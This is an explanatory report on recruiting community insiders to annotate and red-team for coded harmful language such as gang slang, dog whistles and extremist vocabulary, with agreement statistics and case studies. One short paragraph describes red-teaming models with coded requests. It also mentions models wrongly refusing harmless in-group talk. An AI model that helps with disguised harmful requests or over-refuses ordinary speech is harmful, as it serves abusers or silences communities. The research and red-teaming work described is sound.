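# Community insiders as annotators and red-teamers for coded harmful language

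## What is coded harmful language, and who counts as an insider?

Coded harmful language consists of words, emoji or gestures whose harmful meaning is clear to a group but hidden from most other people. Extremist groups use it, as do some online communities built around drugs or self-harm. Platforms, AI developers and academic researchers recruit people who know these communities to help find this language. Some recruits work as annotators, who label examples that engineers use to train or test a system. Others work as red-teamers, who try to make an AI model fail in order to find its faults before other people do.

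*Artificial Intelligence and Inclusion* (Frey, Patton and colleagues, 2018) discusses a Twitter post from Chicago that an outsider would probably misread. Its author is "Jay Smokin" and thinking about a friend. An outsider would probably take Jay for a person, or for slang for a joint, and see a mild remark about drugs and a missed friend. Two former gang members, hired by Columbia University's School of Social Work to interpret such posts, explained that Jay was a rival whom the author had allegedly killed. Calling the marijuana by his name insulted the rival's gang and advertised the killing. The friend was also dead, shot by Chicago police, so the post expressed grief as well.

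Insiders can also recognise harmless posts that outsiders might misread as harmful. Another tweet in the collection looked like a denial of involvement in someone's death. The two men recognised it as a lyric by the Chicago rapper Lil Durk, and the researchers concluded that without such help they would have wrongly classed many lyrics as aggression.

### Types of coded language

A cryptolect is a community's in-group vocabulary, used to exclude or mislead outsiders. De Kock, Talat and colleagues (2025) point out in *IYKYK* that extremists also use theirs to discuss harmless subjects, so the presence of a cryptolect suggests who is talking but not whether what they are saying is harmful.

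A dog whistle is an ordinary-looking expression with a second meaning for a chosen audience. *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* (Mendelsohn, Le Bras and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2019 speech in which the US senator Josh Hawley called for an end to "the cosmopolitan experiment". To most listeners "cosmopolitan" means worldly, but some antisemites use it to mean Jewish, and people who know that usage may hear an attack on Jews. A speaker can always claim to have meant the ordinary sense, which is useful to politicians but makes annotation difficult, because annotators cannot tell from the words alone which sense was intended. A list of forbidden words is little help, because the same word can be harmless in other sentences. *Silent Signals, Loud Impact* (2024) gives the example of "soy", which usually means the food but is sometimes used to mock liberals as weak and effeminate. Mendelsohn and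 colleagues also found that Google's Perspective API, a commercial toxicity detector, rated hateful messages as far less toxic when dog whistles replaced the plain names of groups.

A euphemism replaces a blunt word with a milder or vaguer one. Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026) observe in *Beyond Surface Forms* that users can replace euphemisms once outsiders understand them, so any fixed list goes out of date. Other users keep the blunt word but alter its spelling to get past a filter, as in "coc@!ne". Most people can still recognize the word, so an insider adds little to what any attentive reader would notice.

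Firoozfar and colleagues sort coded expressions into 11 classes according to how the writer conceals the meaning and how a reader recovers it. They deliberately leave out the writer's purpose and the topic. In one of their examples, a creator writes "porn star" as three emoji on TikTok, where a search for the plain term returns nothing. The creator might be advertising, joking or complaining about the search block, and the emoji would be the same in each case, so detecting a code is a separate task from judging whether it is harmful.

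Reclaimed slurs look harmful but often are not. Members of the targeted group use them among themselves without hostility, yet Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) note in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* that automated moderation frequently flags the words as abuse.

### Speaker insiders, target insiders and proxy experts

A speaker insider is someone who has used the code, such as a former gang member, a former extremist or a person who uses drugs. The two men at Columbia were speaker insiders, and their knowledge, which came from lived experience, was hard to extract. At first neither man regarded what he knew as expertise, and both left things out of their notes that they assumed everyone knew. The researchers had them annotate tweets alongside people unfamiliar with gang life until they could see what outsiders didn't know.

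Such knowledge is also local and goes out of date. Frey and colleagues warn that an interpretation from one neighbourhood may not hold in the next, and that conflicts between gangs shift constantly. One of their two experts had recently moved to another community while leaving gang life.

A target insider is a member of the group that the language attacks. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) cites a project in which women journalists labelled harassment aimed at them. Target insiders may know the history of an insult and what it is like to receive it, but they do not necessarily know the code. People who use dog whistles keep changing them so that outsiders will not notice, and the targets are usually among those outsiders. With a reclaimed slur, members of the targeted group are the speakers, so they are the ones who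 know the code.

Proxy experts, such as scholars, clinicians and activists, know the coded language from study or professional work. A good one can compare several communities and explain a term to an engineer, and need not have belonged to a violent movement. But their knowledge is second-hand and may lag behind current usage.

The three also have different interests. A former gang member may want to protect old friends, or to show that he has left them behind. A target insider may want abuse taken down but her own community's speech left alone. A scholar may be concerned about reputation, and an activist about a cause. These interests may not influence a given annotator, but users of a project's labels still need to know which kind of insider it recruited.

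### How labels train and test a moderation system

Bhandari (2023), in *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection*, divides building a dataset into seven steps: defining hate, choosing a source of text, fixing the set of labels, writing guidelines, organising the labelling, picking the annotators and combining their answers. The order can vary, and in practice the steps overlap.

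In an early stage of the Chicago work, *Using Natural Language Processing and Qualitative Analysis to Intervene in Gang Violence* (Patton, McKeown and colleagues, 2016) began with tweets by a 17-year-old gang member and the people she talked to most. Two young men from a Chicago neighbourhood with high rates of violence translated 800 of the tweets, recording their first reaction, the tone and an explanation of the language. Social workers used the translations to write a codebook, which listed 26 categories and guided annotators in applying them. The social workers coded the tweets, met with the young men to ask about unfamiliar expressions, coded the tweets again and merged the categories into aggression, grief and other. Two social work students labelled the test set. Data scientists then trained a classifier, a program that assigns each new tweet to one of the three categories. The insiders'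 knowledge reached the program mostly through labels that other people had applied.

Engineers use labels both to train a program and to test it. During training, the program adjusts until its outputs match the labels on a set of examples. During testing, engineers run it on new examples and count how often its answers match the human annotators' labels. Frey and colleagues stress that a mistake in the human labels can therefore go unnoticed. If annotators mistake the "Jay" post for small talk in the training set, and do the same with similar posts in the test set, the program learns the error and scores higher for repeating it.

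Combining annotators' answers can also erase what an insider knows. According to Bhandari, the Perspective API's developers use the share of annotators who find a text toxic as the training target, so a text that three of ten find toxic gets a score of 0.3. If only one annotator in ten knows a code, a post that uses it would get 0.1, and a majority vote would label it harmless.

With large language models, a developer can now put the codebook in the model's instructions and skip the training examples. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) had 13 models and three doctoral students use the same codebooks to classify texts from 14 political science studies. All but the oldest model agreed with the students about as well as the students agreed with each other. The topics included taxes and gun control, so the result may not carry over to coded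 language, which is designed to mislead.

Human labels are still needed for testing. Firoozfar and colleagues had two trained annotators label 2,000 social media posts and used the labels to test three models. Adding their written classification of codes to the instructions raised the accuracy of GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model since superseded, from 78.5 to 84.3 per cent. As models take over routine labelling, insiders will probably be most useful in writing the codebook and checking the test set.

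Annotators label existing posts, while red-teamers test a model by writing new prompts, studying its responses and trying another approach if a response was safe. With coded language, the model may fail to recognise a coded request and help with it, or it may mistake harmless in-group talk for a threat and refuse. Red-teamers have to write the code convincingly, which can be harder than recognising it.

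Annotation and red-teaming results also need different handling. Labels on a random sample of posts let a company estimate how often its system errs. Red-teamers deliberately look for failures, so the number they find depends on their skill and time and is a poor guide to how often ordinary users will encounter one. Red-teaming also requires labeling, because someone must decide whether each response was a failure.

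### Prescriptive and descriptive labelling

Röttger and colleagues proposed the terms "prescriptive" for labelling in which annotators apply a fixed rule and "descriptive" for labelling in which each annotator records their own judgement. They argue that anyone building a dataset should choose between the two at the start. A company enforcing a content policy needs prescriptive labels, while a researcher studying how opinions about hate speech vary needs descriptive ones.

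They ran an experiment to show the difference. Sixty annotators, in three groups of 20, labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The first group said whether they personally felt each post was hateful. The second judged whether each post met the criteria for hate speech, using detailed guidelines. The third answered the same question as the second but had only a short definition. Agreement was measured with Fleiss's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The group giving personal views scored 0.20, the group with detailed guidelines 0.78, and the group with the short definition 0.15. Asking people to apply criteria therefore improved agreement only when the criteria were spelled out. Nakamura and colleagues saw a similar effect when they rewrote a vague codebook with explicit rules for what to include and exclude. Agreement among their three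 human coders rose from about 0.27 to 0.64.

Under a prescriptive scheme, disagreement between annotators is a problem to fix, because either an annotator misapplied the rule or the rule was unclear. Under a descriptive scheme, it may be what the researcher wanted to record, though it can also result from carelessness.

"Bias" changes meaning in the same way. *Multimodal Social Media Analysis for Gang Violence Prevention* (2018) reports that, in the Chicago project, social work students considered a raised middle finger disrespectful while the insiders considered it neutral. If the rule counts every obscene gesture as aggression, the insiders' labels are wrong, and they are biased because they all err in one direction. If the rule counts only gestures that gang members would take as a provocation, the students' labels are biased. If the question is whether the picture looks aggressive to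 the person labelling it, both groups have answered truthfully and no single label is biased. The choice of annotators can still introduce bias, for instance if a project presents the views of two men as those of young people across Chicago. Röttger and colleagues therefore say that a descriptive project must decide whose beliefs it aims to represent, and that representing them properly can take dozens or hundreds of annotators for each post.

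Bhandari concludes from the distinction that projects should recruit insiders when they want insiders' perspective, and can accept outsiders when a precise codebook leaves little to personal judgement. This is only partly right for coded language, because an annotator has to work out what an expression meant before deciding whether it breaks a rule, and a codebook can explain a code only if someone who knew the code helped write the codebook. Even then, the meaning may be uncertain. The two men at Columbia sometimes read the same tweet differently, and Frey and colleagues doubted that every post had one right interpretation.

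### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of posts on which annotators give the same label. It is misleading when harmful posts are rare, because two people who flag almost nothing will agree most of the time whatever they think of the difficult cases. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

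A value of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance level, and a negative value means that annotators disagree more than chance would predict.

If two annotators each flag 10 of 100 posts, and 5 of those posts are the same, they both leave 85 unflagged. They therefore agree on 90 posts, and observed disagreement is 0.10. The disagreement expected by chance is the probability that two labels drawn at random from all 200 will differ. Since 20 of the labels are flags and 180 are not, that probability is (2 × 20 × 180) / (200 × 199), or about 0.181. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.10/0.181, or about 0.45. If each annotator had flagged half of the posts, the same 90 per cent agreement would have given an alpha of 0.80.

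| | Flags rare | Flags common |
|---|---|---|
| Both annotators flag | 5 | 45 |
| Only the first flags | 5 | 5 |
| Only the second flags | 5 | 5 |
| Neither flags | 85 | 45 |
| Percentage agreement | 90 | 90 |
| Observed disagreement | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Disagreement expected by chance | 0.181 | 0.503 |
| Alpha | 0.45 | 0.80 |

The same thing happens with real data. On one of the political science tasks, Nakamura and colleagues' three coders agreed 90 per cent of the time, but alpha was 0.37. The researchers caution that in a sample of 100 texts with few positives, changing a single label can change alpha a lot. In the worked example, sharing 6 flags instead of 5 would raise alpha from 0.45 to 0.56.

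Researchers often treat a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.8 as the threshold for strong reliability, which *SPOT* (2025), a dataset of French online conversations, takes from Krippendorff. This threshold suits prescriptive work, but in a descriptive project a low alpha may only show that annotators hold different views. *SLAyiNG* (2025), a dataset of queer slang, notes that alpha is also undefined when every annotator gives every post the same label, because observed and expected disagreement are both zero.

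Alpha also doesn't distinguish systematic bias from random error, which *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* lists among its drawbacks. Two outsiders who both missed the meaning of the "Jay" post would fully agree about it, and their alpha would be higher than if one of them had understood it.

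## Do insiders read messages that trained outsiders miss?

Researchers can test whether insiders understand more than outsiders by having both label the same posts and then asking why their labels differ. The Chicago gang-tweet project did this and found clear cases where local people understood a message that trained students missed. How often this happens is less certain, because nobody had an independent record of what the posts meant.

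### What the Chicago insiders recognised

Frey and colleagues had the two former gang members interpret 185 tweets drawn at random from the project's collection. Once the men accepted that their knowledge was expertise, their notes covered far more than vocabulary. The paper lists seven kinds of insight, including emoji, song lyrics, people, places and the history between gangs. A clapping-hands emoji could refer to shooting someone. A user might give a party's location by naming a landmark that only residents knew, or mention a name that locals would recognise as someone who had recently died.

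Outsiders can learn some of this. One student annotator read a tweet that used emoji in place of several words. The two men had never interpreted that tweet, but the student knew from their notes on other tweets that clapping hands stood for "clapped", meaning shot, and that "lacking" meant being off guard or unarmed when rivals appear. The student took the tweet as a warning not to go out without a gun. That reading is plausible, but it is still the student's inference from the men's notes.

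A glossary remains useful for a while because words recur, but it cannot track the shifting conflicts between gangs. When the men's notes contained little new vocabulary, the researchers narrowed the men's job to answering the students' questions, labelling a random sample of posts and choosing between interpretations when two students disagreed.

### How much did insiders improve the software?

Frey and colleagues say the project also drew on the insiders' interpretations to build its own part-of-speech tagger, a program that labels each word as a noun, a verb and so on. Other programs use these labels as clues to meaning. The project's tagger labelled 89.8 per cent of words correctly, compared with 81.5 per cent for a tagger that Carnegie Mellon University had designed for ordinary tweets.

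This evidence is weaker than it looks. Blevins, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2016), in *Automatically Processing Tweets from Gang-Involved Youth*, report those figures for a development set, the tweets used to adjust a program while it is being built. On a separate test set, the project's tagger scored 81.5 per cent and the Carnegie Mellon tagger 78.0, so the lead shrank from 8.3 points to 3.5. The annotators who supplied the correct answers were also often unfamiliar with the language. One took "stony spot" for an ordinary description and the other for the name of a place. One annotator tagged the training set and the other tagged the test set, which Blevins and colleagues think explains the fall in accuracy. If so, the tagger may have learned one outsider's tagging habits as well as the local grammar.

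It was also trained on 616 tweets by people in the community, which were not in the Carnegie Mellon tagger's training data. Those tweets might have improved any tagger, whether or not an insider had explained them.

The project's phrasebook is better evidence. A young man from the neighbourhood explained the tweets to the team, which translated about 400 of them into standard English. A program then matched each unfamiliar word, such as "smoke", which could mean "kill", to its translation. 83.2 per cent of the program's translations were correct, compared with 45.1 per cent of the definitions in Wiktionary, a volunteer-written dictionary.

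Two years later, however, software could pick up much of this vocabulary without a translator. Chang, Zhong and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Gang-Involved Escalation on Social Media Using Context*, collected about a million unlabelled tweets from 279 users in the same social network. A program inferred each word's meaning from the words that tended to appear near it. It learned that "thirsty" could describe someone eager to do something, and a classifier using these meanings recognised a tweet about a friend who was ready to kill, which a classifier relying on general Twitter language had missed.

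Chang and colleagues measured success with the F1 score, which combines precision, the share of flagged tweets that deserved the flag, with recall, the share of deserving tweets that the program flagged:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The classifier's average score across aggression, loss and other was 0.67 out of 1 with meanings learned from the network's own tweets, and 0.63 with meanings learned from Twitter in general. Meanings learned from tweets in the part of Chicago's South Side where the gangs were based also scored about 0.63. The source of the text therefore mattered, and finding the right accounts took people who knew the network. With an older type of classifier, the learned meanings did about as well as the phrasebook (0.648 against 0.653).

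Insiders may therefore be less necessary for translating words than the early Chicago work suggested. But Chang and colleagues still relied on young people from the area to help settle disagreements about which tweets were aggressive.

### Community experts and students label the same tweets

In *Annotating Twitter Data from Vulnerable Populations*, Patton, Blandfort and colleagues compared local people with trained outsiders. Two community experts and two social work students labelled 1,851 tweets with images for aggression, loss and substance use. A violence prevention organisation chose the experts because they knew the local language and gang activity. One was a man in his early twenties who lived in the community, and the other was a woman in her late twenties who was an outreach worker for the organisation. Both experts and one of the students were African American.

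The students had far more preparation than a typical online annotator, so anything they missed was probably not due to a lack of effort. They studied the city's geography and gang rivalries, spent a week observing 20 Twitter accounts from the collection, and labelled 100 practice posts, which a trainer reviewed.

The table gives the percentage of tweets that each person marked, followed by the correlations between their labels. A correlation of 1 means two sets of labels match perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

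| | Aggression | Loss | Substance use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student 1 (%) | 2.9 | 15.9 | 11.7 |
| Student 2 (%) | 4.8 | 15.3 | 17.2 |
| Expert 1 (%) | 13.4 | 18.6 | 12.6 |
| Expert 2 (%) | 20.3 | 11.8 | 12.3 |
| Correlation between students | 0.23 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Correlation between experts | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Correlation between the two groups | 0.38 | 0.84 | 0.78 |

The students labelled loss and substance use much as the experts did, and on loss they even agreed with each other more than the experts did. The large gap between students and experts is in aggression.

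The two students agreed with each other about aggression on 94.3 per cent of tweets, and the two experts agreed on 86.6 per cent. The students' correlation is nevertheless lower because they flagged so few tweets. The published percentages imply that both students flagged about 20 tweets, while only one student flagged each of about 105 others. Both experts flagged about 190 tweets, while only one expert flagged each of about 250 others.

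By the same arithmetic, at least one student flagged about 125 tweets as aggressive, and at least one expert also flagged about 105 of those. The students therefore rarely saw aggression where neither expert did, but the experts saw it in about 330 tweets that neither student flagged.

Trained outsiders can be more consistent than this. Chang and colleagues' annotators labelled the text of tweets from the same community, and their agreement on aggression reached 0.94 on Cohen's kappa, another chance-corrected measure, before anyone settled their disagreements. They looked separately for insults, threats, bragging and similar behaviour, and the researchers then merged these into one category, which may have raised agreement. Outsiders may also have found images harder to label than text.

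### Hand gestures and joints

The groups disagreed about aggression in 42 per cent of the 572 tweets with hand gestures, but in only about 9 per cent of the rest. Roughly 240 of the 350 disagreements therefore involved tweets with gestures. The experts knew that "throwing up" a gang's sign shows affiliation with the gang, whereas "throwing down" the sign shows disrespect towards it. A gesture made no significant difference to whether the students called a tweet aggressive, and they disagreed with each other mainly over pictures of handguns.

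Patton and colleagues conclude that adding more students would probably not have revealed that gestures mattered. This is the study's best argument for recruiting insiders, because when every outsider overlooks a sign, their labels contain no disagreement to prompt a researcher to investigate. However, the two experts disagreed about aggression in 29 per cent of the gesture pictures, so recognising a gesture did not settle whether it was aggressive.

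The pattern was reversed for the 185 pictures of a joint. The students and experts disagreed about substance use in about a quarter of them, and in roughly 95 per cent of those disagreements, the students had marked it and the experts had not.

*Multimodal Social Media Analysis for Gang Violence Prevention*, which describes the same data, defines substance use to include images that show any substance other than alcohol or cigarettes, so the students were right by that definition. The experts may have regarded the joint as an unremarkable detail in a picture about something else. Nobody had taught them a definition, because the researchers wanted to learn how people from the community would understand the categories. In Röttger and colleagues' terms, the experts' task was descriptive, while the students' task was closer to prescriptive labelling.

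The same difference in instructions may explain part of the gap in aggression. The project defined aggression as an insult, a threat, a mention of physical violence or a plan for retaliation. An expert with no definition could reasonably have counted other things as well.

Insiders can correct false alarms as well as find hidden threats, since the students also found meanings that were probably not there. The students sometimes misread "asl", which in these tweets was a phonetic spelling of "as hell". The groups also disagreed more often about substance use when a picture included a handgun, and usually the students had marked it. Patton and colleagues attribute this to what the students associated with guns in pictures of young African Americans.

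### Were the experts right?

The researchers interviewed each expert about 40 tweets, covering 60 different tweets in all, roughly a tenth of the disagreements. One expert had labelled a picture of a handmade card as loss because she recognised it as a kind that people make in prison and send home. Both experts identified a house with a queue outside as a place that sold drugs, and recognised a set of drawn faces as well-known local rappers who had died.

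These examples are the most convincing because someone could check whether the rappers are dead. A student could not have learned who they were by practising with slang, and *Multimodal Social Media Analysis for Gang Violence Prevention* reports that recognising a person in the picture was the most common reason for disagreement. The interviews establish that insiders sometimes see what trained outsiders cannot, but not that the experts were right about most of the 330 tweets that only they called aggressive.

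The experts admitted that they had sometimes chosen the wrong label by accident. Patton and colleagues suspect this happened because the experts worked quickly, usually finishing a set of tweets within 48 hours. These mistakes probably explain little of the gap, because accidental labels would be scattered across all three categories, while the experts' extra labels were concentrated in aggression, especially in pictures with gestures.

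A difference in motive is harder to rule out. Patton and colleagues suggest that the experts may have flagged more tweets to keep their community safe. An expert who missed a threat might lose someone they knew, while for a student a missed threat was a minor inconvenience. The students may also have avoided labels that they worried would reinforce stereotypes of young Black people as violent. An expert and a student could therefore have understood a post the same way and still labelled it differently.

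The study did not test this explanation. A simple test would be to ask every annotator what the gesture means and whether the post is aggressive. Students who got the meaning wrong would lack knowledge, while those who got it right but still did not flag the post would be applying a different threshold.

Each group also had only two people. Expert 2 flagged one and a half times as many tweets as Expert 1, so another pair of residents might have produced quite different totals. The paper's confidence intervals (11.4 to 15.4 per cent for Expert 1) reflect the number of tweets each person labelled but don't measure how much residents differ from one another. Larger studies of rater identity are better suited to that question.

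*Expressions of loss predict aggressive comments on Twitter among gang-involved youth* (2018), a paper from the wider project, reports that aggressive tweets became more common in the two days after a tweet expressing loss. This is a partial check on the labels, since purely arbitrary ones would not produce that pattern. But the project trained its annotators to consider recent events when interpreting a post, so they may have been quicker to see aggression after a death. The finding also does not compare experts with students.

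A stronger test would compare each group's labels with what happened offline. Blevins and colleagues identified the link between aggression on Twitter and in the real world as a subject for future work. Accuracy matters because someone could die if annotators miss a threat, and an innocent person could be harmed if police rely on a post wrongly labeled as a threat.

### Predicting where experts and students will disagree

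Few people have the experts' knowledge, and labelling takes up their time. Patton and colleagues therefore tested whether a program could pick out the tweets on which experts and students would disagree. They used logistic regression, a simple statistical model that turns a weighted sum into a probability:

probability of disagreement = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + b₉x₉))

Each of the nine features, x, is 1 if the picture contains a particular thing, such as a handgun, a hand gesture or money, and 0 if it does not. Training sets the weights, b, to the values that best fit the tweets with known labels from both groups.

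After training on 50 tweets, the model predicted disagreement on the rest with an F1 score of about 0.55, compared with about 0.25 for random guessing at the overall rate of disagreement. The researchers also tried the 500 most common words and emoji as features, but these made the predictions worse. With so many words and so few tweets, the model learned coincidences that did not hold for new tweets.

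A project could use such a model to reduce the number of tweets that experts label. Students would label every tweet, and experts would label a small first batch. The model would then pick out the remaining tweets on which the two groups were likely to differ, and the experts would review only those. Patton and colleagues suggest using the experts' answers to train other annotators and content moderators.

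The model may not have learned anything very subtle. If a project simply sent the experts every tweet with a hand gesture in its picture, they would see 31 per cent of the tweets. About 42 per cent of those would be real disagreements about aggression, and these would make up about 69 per cent of all such disagreements. That gives an F1 of about 0.52, close to the model's score. The comparison is rough, because the model was predicting disagreement on any of the three categories, but it suggests that one good rule from an insider could achieve much of the model's performance.

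Two other problems would arise in practice. People had marked the nine features by hand. When *Multimodal Social Media Analysis for Gang Violence Prevention* tried to detect them automatically in the Twitter pictures, average precision (where 1 is perfect) was only 0.28 for hand gestures and 0.13 for handguns. Current vision models would probably do better. The model also cannot detect clues that nobody has listed. A handmade card from prison is not among the nine features, so its presence would not in itself lead the model to send a tweet to an expert. Experts should therefore also see a random sample of the tweets that the model classifies as safe.

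### Teenagers, parents, moderators and AI models

*Understanding Gen Alpha's Digital Language* (Mehta and Giunchiglia, 2025) covers a much larger community than the one city's gangs that the Chicago experts knew. It studies Generation Alpha, which it defines as people born between 2010 and 2024. These children can be both speaker insiders and target insiders, because they use the slang and their classmates may use it to bully them. For example, "let him cook" can encourage a player who is doing well or mock one who is about to lose.

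The study tested 24 children aged 11 to 14, 18 parents, 12 professional moderators and four AI models on 100 expressions. It scored them on whether they identified each expression's basic meaning, how that meaning changed with context, and whether the expression could be harmful.

| | Children | Parents | Moderators | Claude | GPT-4 | Gemini | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic meaning (%) | 98.0 | 68.0 | 72.0 | 68.1 | 64.2 | 62.4 | 58.3 |
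| Context (%) | 96.0 | 42.0 | 45.0 | 56.2 | 52.3 | 48.7 | 42.1 |
| Possible harm (%) | 92.0 | 35.0 | 38.0 | 42.3 | 38.4 | 36.2 | 32.5 |

The children's scores are partly circular because Mehta and Giunchiglia judged both people and models by the same criteria, against meanings that Generation Alpha participants had validated. According to 404 Media's *AI Models And Parents Don’t Understand ‘Let Him Cook’*, Mehta was about to start ninth grade and recruited 24 of her friends to help create the list of phrases. The paper describes its 24 child participants as a stratified sample, which is hard to reconcile with a group of friends if they are the same children. The children's score of 98 per cent may mainly show that they agreed with answers they had helped to define.

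The groups also did different tasks. The children explained expressions in their own words and had screenshots to show the context. Parents filled in an online questionnaire, and the models received each expression without any surrounding conversation. These differences may explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it, because the gap is so wide on context and harm.

The comparison between parents and moderators is more informative, because neither group helped to write the answers. The moderators had experience on platforms for young people but scored only three or four points higher than the parents. That difference could easily be due to chance, because each group had so few people. Professional experience seems to have been a poor substitute for using the slang, at least when the slang was new. Parents recognised only 31 per cent of expressions less than three months old.

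Claude, the best of the four models, scored higher than both groups of adults on context and harm. Newer models have since replaced all four, so the scores are a poor guide to what AI can understand now. Some more recent evidence suggests that AI systems still use dated slang. In *Detecting AI Impostors* (2026), middle-school pupils tried to identify AI agents during a live group activity. One pupil said slang was the most obvious clue because some agents said "fam", which the pupil had not heard anyone say for about three years. But using slang convincingly is a different skill from understanding it, so an agent that sounds out of date might still recognise a current insult.

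## Who can label extremist slang?

Extremist slang goes out of date as teenagers' slang does, but its users are much harder to hire. A project that needs labels can choose from four groups: current members of an extremist movement and former members (both speaker insiders), members of the groups that the movement attacks (target insiders), and scholars who study it (proxy experts).

Much of the evidence comes from two online forums. Stormfront, which opened in 1995, is for white supremacists. Incels is for "involuntary celibates", men who cannot find a romantic partner and often blame women for it. *Red Flags and Cherry Picking* (2026) describes incels as an extremist community characterised by misogyny, racism and glorification of violence.

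### Current members

A current member knows what a word means now and stays up to date by talking to other members. This is a real advantage in labelling incel slang. De Kock and colleagues cite the linguist Ksenija Bogetić, who wrote in 2023 that incel language was developing almost too fast for linguists to describe. But a member may know only one part of a movement. Scrivens and Chermak (2025), in *Understanding the Online Posting Behaviours of Violent and Non-Violent Right-Wing Extremists*, report that a younger generation has moved from the old forums to Telegram, Discord and gaming platforms. A long-standing Stormfront user may therefore not know how this younger generation talks.

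The case against hiring current members is strong. According to *Red Flags and Cherry Picking*, incels overwhelmingly voice support for misogynistic violence, so an employer may be paying someone who shares that view. A member also has a reason to label the movement's posts as harmless, or to tell friends which codes the moderators have learned. The employer could test for honesty by mixing in posts whose meaning it already knows, but a dishonest member could label the well-known codes correctly and lie about the new ones.

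Researchers can learn from members without employing them. De Kock and colleagues collected all 19.4 million public posts made on the two forums up to November 2024. They further trained a small language model on these posts and then tested how well it rated the radicalism of English texts. In the best case, training on the incel posts raised its F1 score from 56.9 to 62.1 out of 100. The test texts were mostly jihadist and alt-right, so some of what the model learned was not specific to one ideology.

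Scrivens and Chermak also recommend interviewing or surveying current and former members of newer movements about how they post. Interviewees can lie as easily as annotators can, but researchers can compare their answers with their posts.

### Former extremists

A former extremist may know things that posts don't reveal, such as which users have been violent offline. Ryan Scrivens and four colleagues described a study that used this knowledge in an article for GNET, a research network on extremism and technology. Someone who had spent more than ten years in the North American far right reviewed about 7,000 usernames from a Stormfront sub-forum and identified 49 users as having been violent offline and 50 as non-violent extremists. The violent users had written about 260 posts each on average, compared with about 350 for the non-violent users, so an analyst who looked only at the most active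 users would have tended to miss the violent ones.

The informant labelled people, and the study did not test whether a former extremist reads slang better than a scholar. The 99 users are unlikely to be typical, because they are the ones this informant could identify. The lead researcher asked the informant to explain each choice in detail, which might expose a careless guess but could not prove that a user had been violent. Scrivens and his co-authors acknowledge that the labels depend on one person, and suggest checking them against court records, news reports and a database of extremist crimes. Any mistake could have carried over into other papers, since Scrivens and Chermak describe a series of papers based on the same research project.

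Since about 2011, prevention programmes have employed former extremists as mentors, speakers, researchers and consultants. Public evidence that platforms employ them to moderate or label posts is hard to find. The closest thing to a hiring guide is *Standards for Employing Formers in P/CVE* (preventing and countering violent extremism), by Clubb, Sengfelder and colleagues (2024). Forty-six people with experience of such programmes rated 90 proposed rules, and a later workshop decided which rules should apply everywhere.

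Several of the resulting standards would suit a labelling project. Employers should vet a former extremist over more than one meeting, start with a trial period, and build teams that combine professional training with lived experience. They should look for people who have distanced themselves from the old ideology and be wary of anyone motivated mainly by money or status. Clubb and colleagues also list a guideline that a person should have been out of violent extremism for at least two years, though there was less agreement on making this a universal rule.

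That guideline makes sense for someone who will mentor people trying to leave a movement. Its drawback for labelling is that everything the person learned as a member will be at least two years old. A former extremist could catch up by reading current posts, as scholars do, though returning to that material may be distressing. Over time, the person's advantage will probably lie less in knowing new words than in knowing the movement's symbols, acronyms and history.

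CREST's *A Systematic Review of Post-2017 Research on Disengagement and Deradicalisation* concludes that some former extremists relapse but that this appears to be uncommon, so relapse seems to be a smaller problem than employers might fear. But staying out of a movement does not make someone a good annotator. Annotators have to apply a codebook consistently and admit when they don't know a word, and experience of extremism doesn't teach either skill. Life After Hate, an American organisation that helps people leave violent extremism, makes a similar point about mentoring, that having left a movement does not mean a person can help others leave.

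No published study appears to have compared former extremists' labels with scholars' labels on the same posts. Malet, Galloway and colleagues (2025) note in *Insider perspectives* that few studies have assessed what former extremists add even to prevention work, where they are an established part of the workforce.

Such a study would not be difficult to run. Researchers could give both groups the same recent posts and ask what each unfamiliar word means. They could choose words that forum members had explained to newcomers elsewhere and use those explanations as an answer key that neither group had written. Including words of different ages would show how quickly a former extremist's knowledge goes out of date.

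### Members of targeted groups

Members of a targeted group who know the history of an insult may recognise old conspiracy theories that an outsider might take for ordinary political complaint. To keep up with newer codes, organisations that represent these groups employ staff to monitor extremists and write glossaries.

The American Jewish Committee publishes one such glossary, Translate Hate, which covers antisemitic terms, themes and memes. Catholic commentators annotated some entries for a separate edition, which the US bishops' conference announced in *New Glossary Breaks Ground in Tackling Antisemitism Through a Catholic Lens*. The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), a Jewish organisation that also monitors other kinds of extremism, had a larger glossary with more than 1,000 entries.

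The ADL withdrew its glossary in autumn 2025, saying that a growing number of entries were outdated and that people had intentionally misrepresented other entries. But JTA's *ADL deletes ‘Glossary of Extremism and Hate’ amid flurry of right-wing criticism* (2025) reports that the withdrawal came a day after Elon Musk called the ADL a hate group, and that conservatives had been attacking its entry on the activist group Turning Point USA. Outdated entries and political pressure may both have contributed.

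The loss affects labelling projects too. *FASCIST-O-METER* (Garrido Veliz, Semmann and colleagues, 2025) drew on ADL resources for its guide to labelling neo-fascist posts. A project that relies on someone else's glossary should keep a dated copy, because the glossary may disappear and because old posts are easier to interpret with definitions from the same period.

Members of a targeted group may disagree about what counts as an attack on them, which is the main difficulty with hiring them as annotators. JTA notes that left-wing critics fault the ADL for equating anti-Zionism with antisemitism, while the far-right Jewish group Betar US, which the ADL had listed in the glossary, welcomed its removal. Hiring Jewish annotators would therefore not settle which definition of antisemitism a project was using.

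*Evaluating Large Language Models for Antisemitic Incident Classification* (Halevy, Mendelsohn and colleagues, 2026) used 4,410 reports of incidents on university campuses, written and labelled by staff of the AMCHA Initiative, a group that campaigns against antisemitism. The researchers left out reports that AMCHA had labelled only with categories about hostility to Israel, and kept the kinds of incident that two competing definitions of antisemitism both cover. This made the labels less controversial, but it also meant the data could not help with the most disputed cases.

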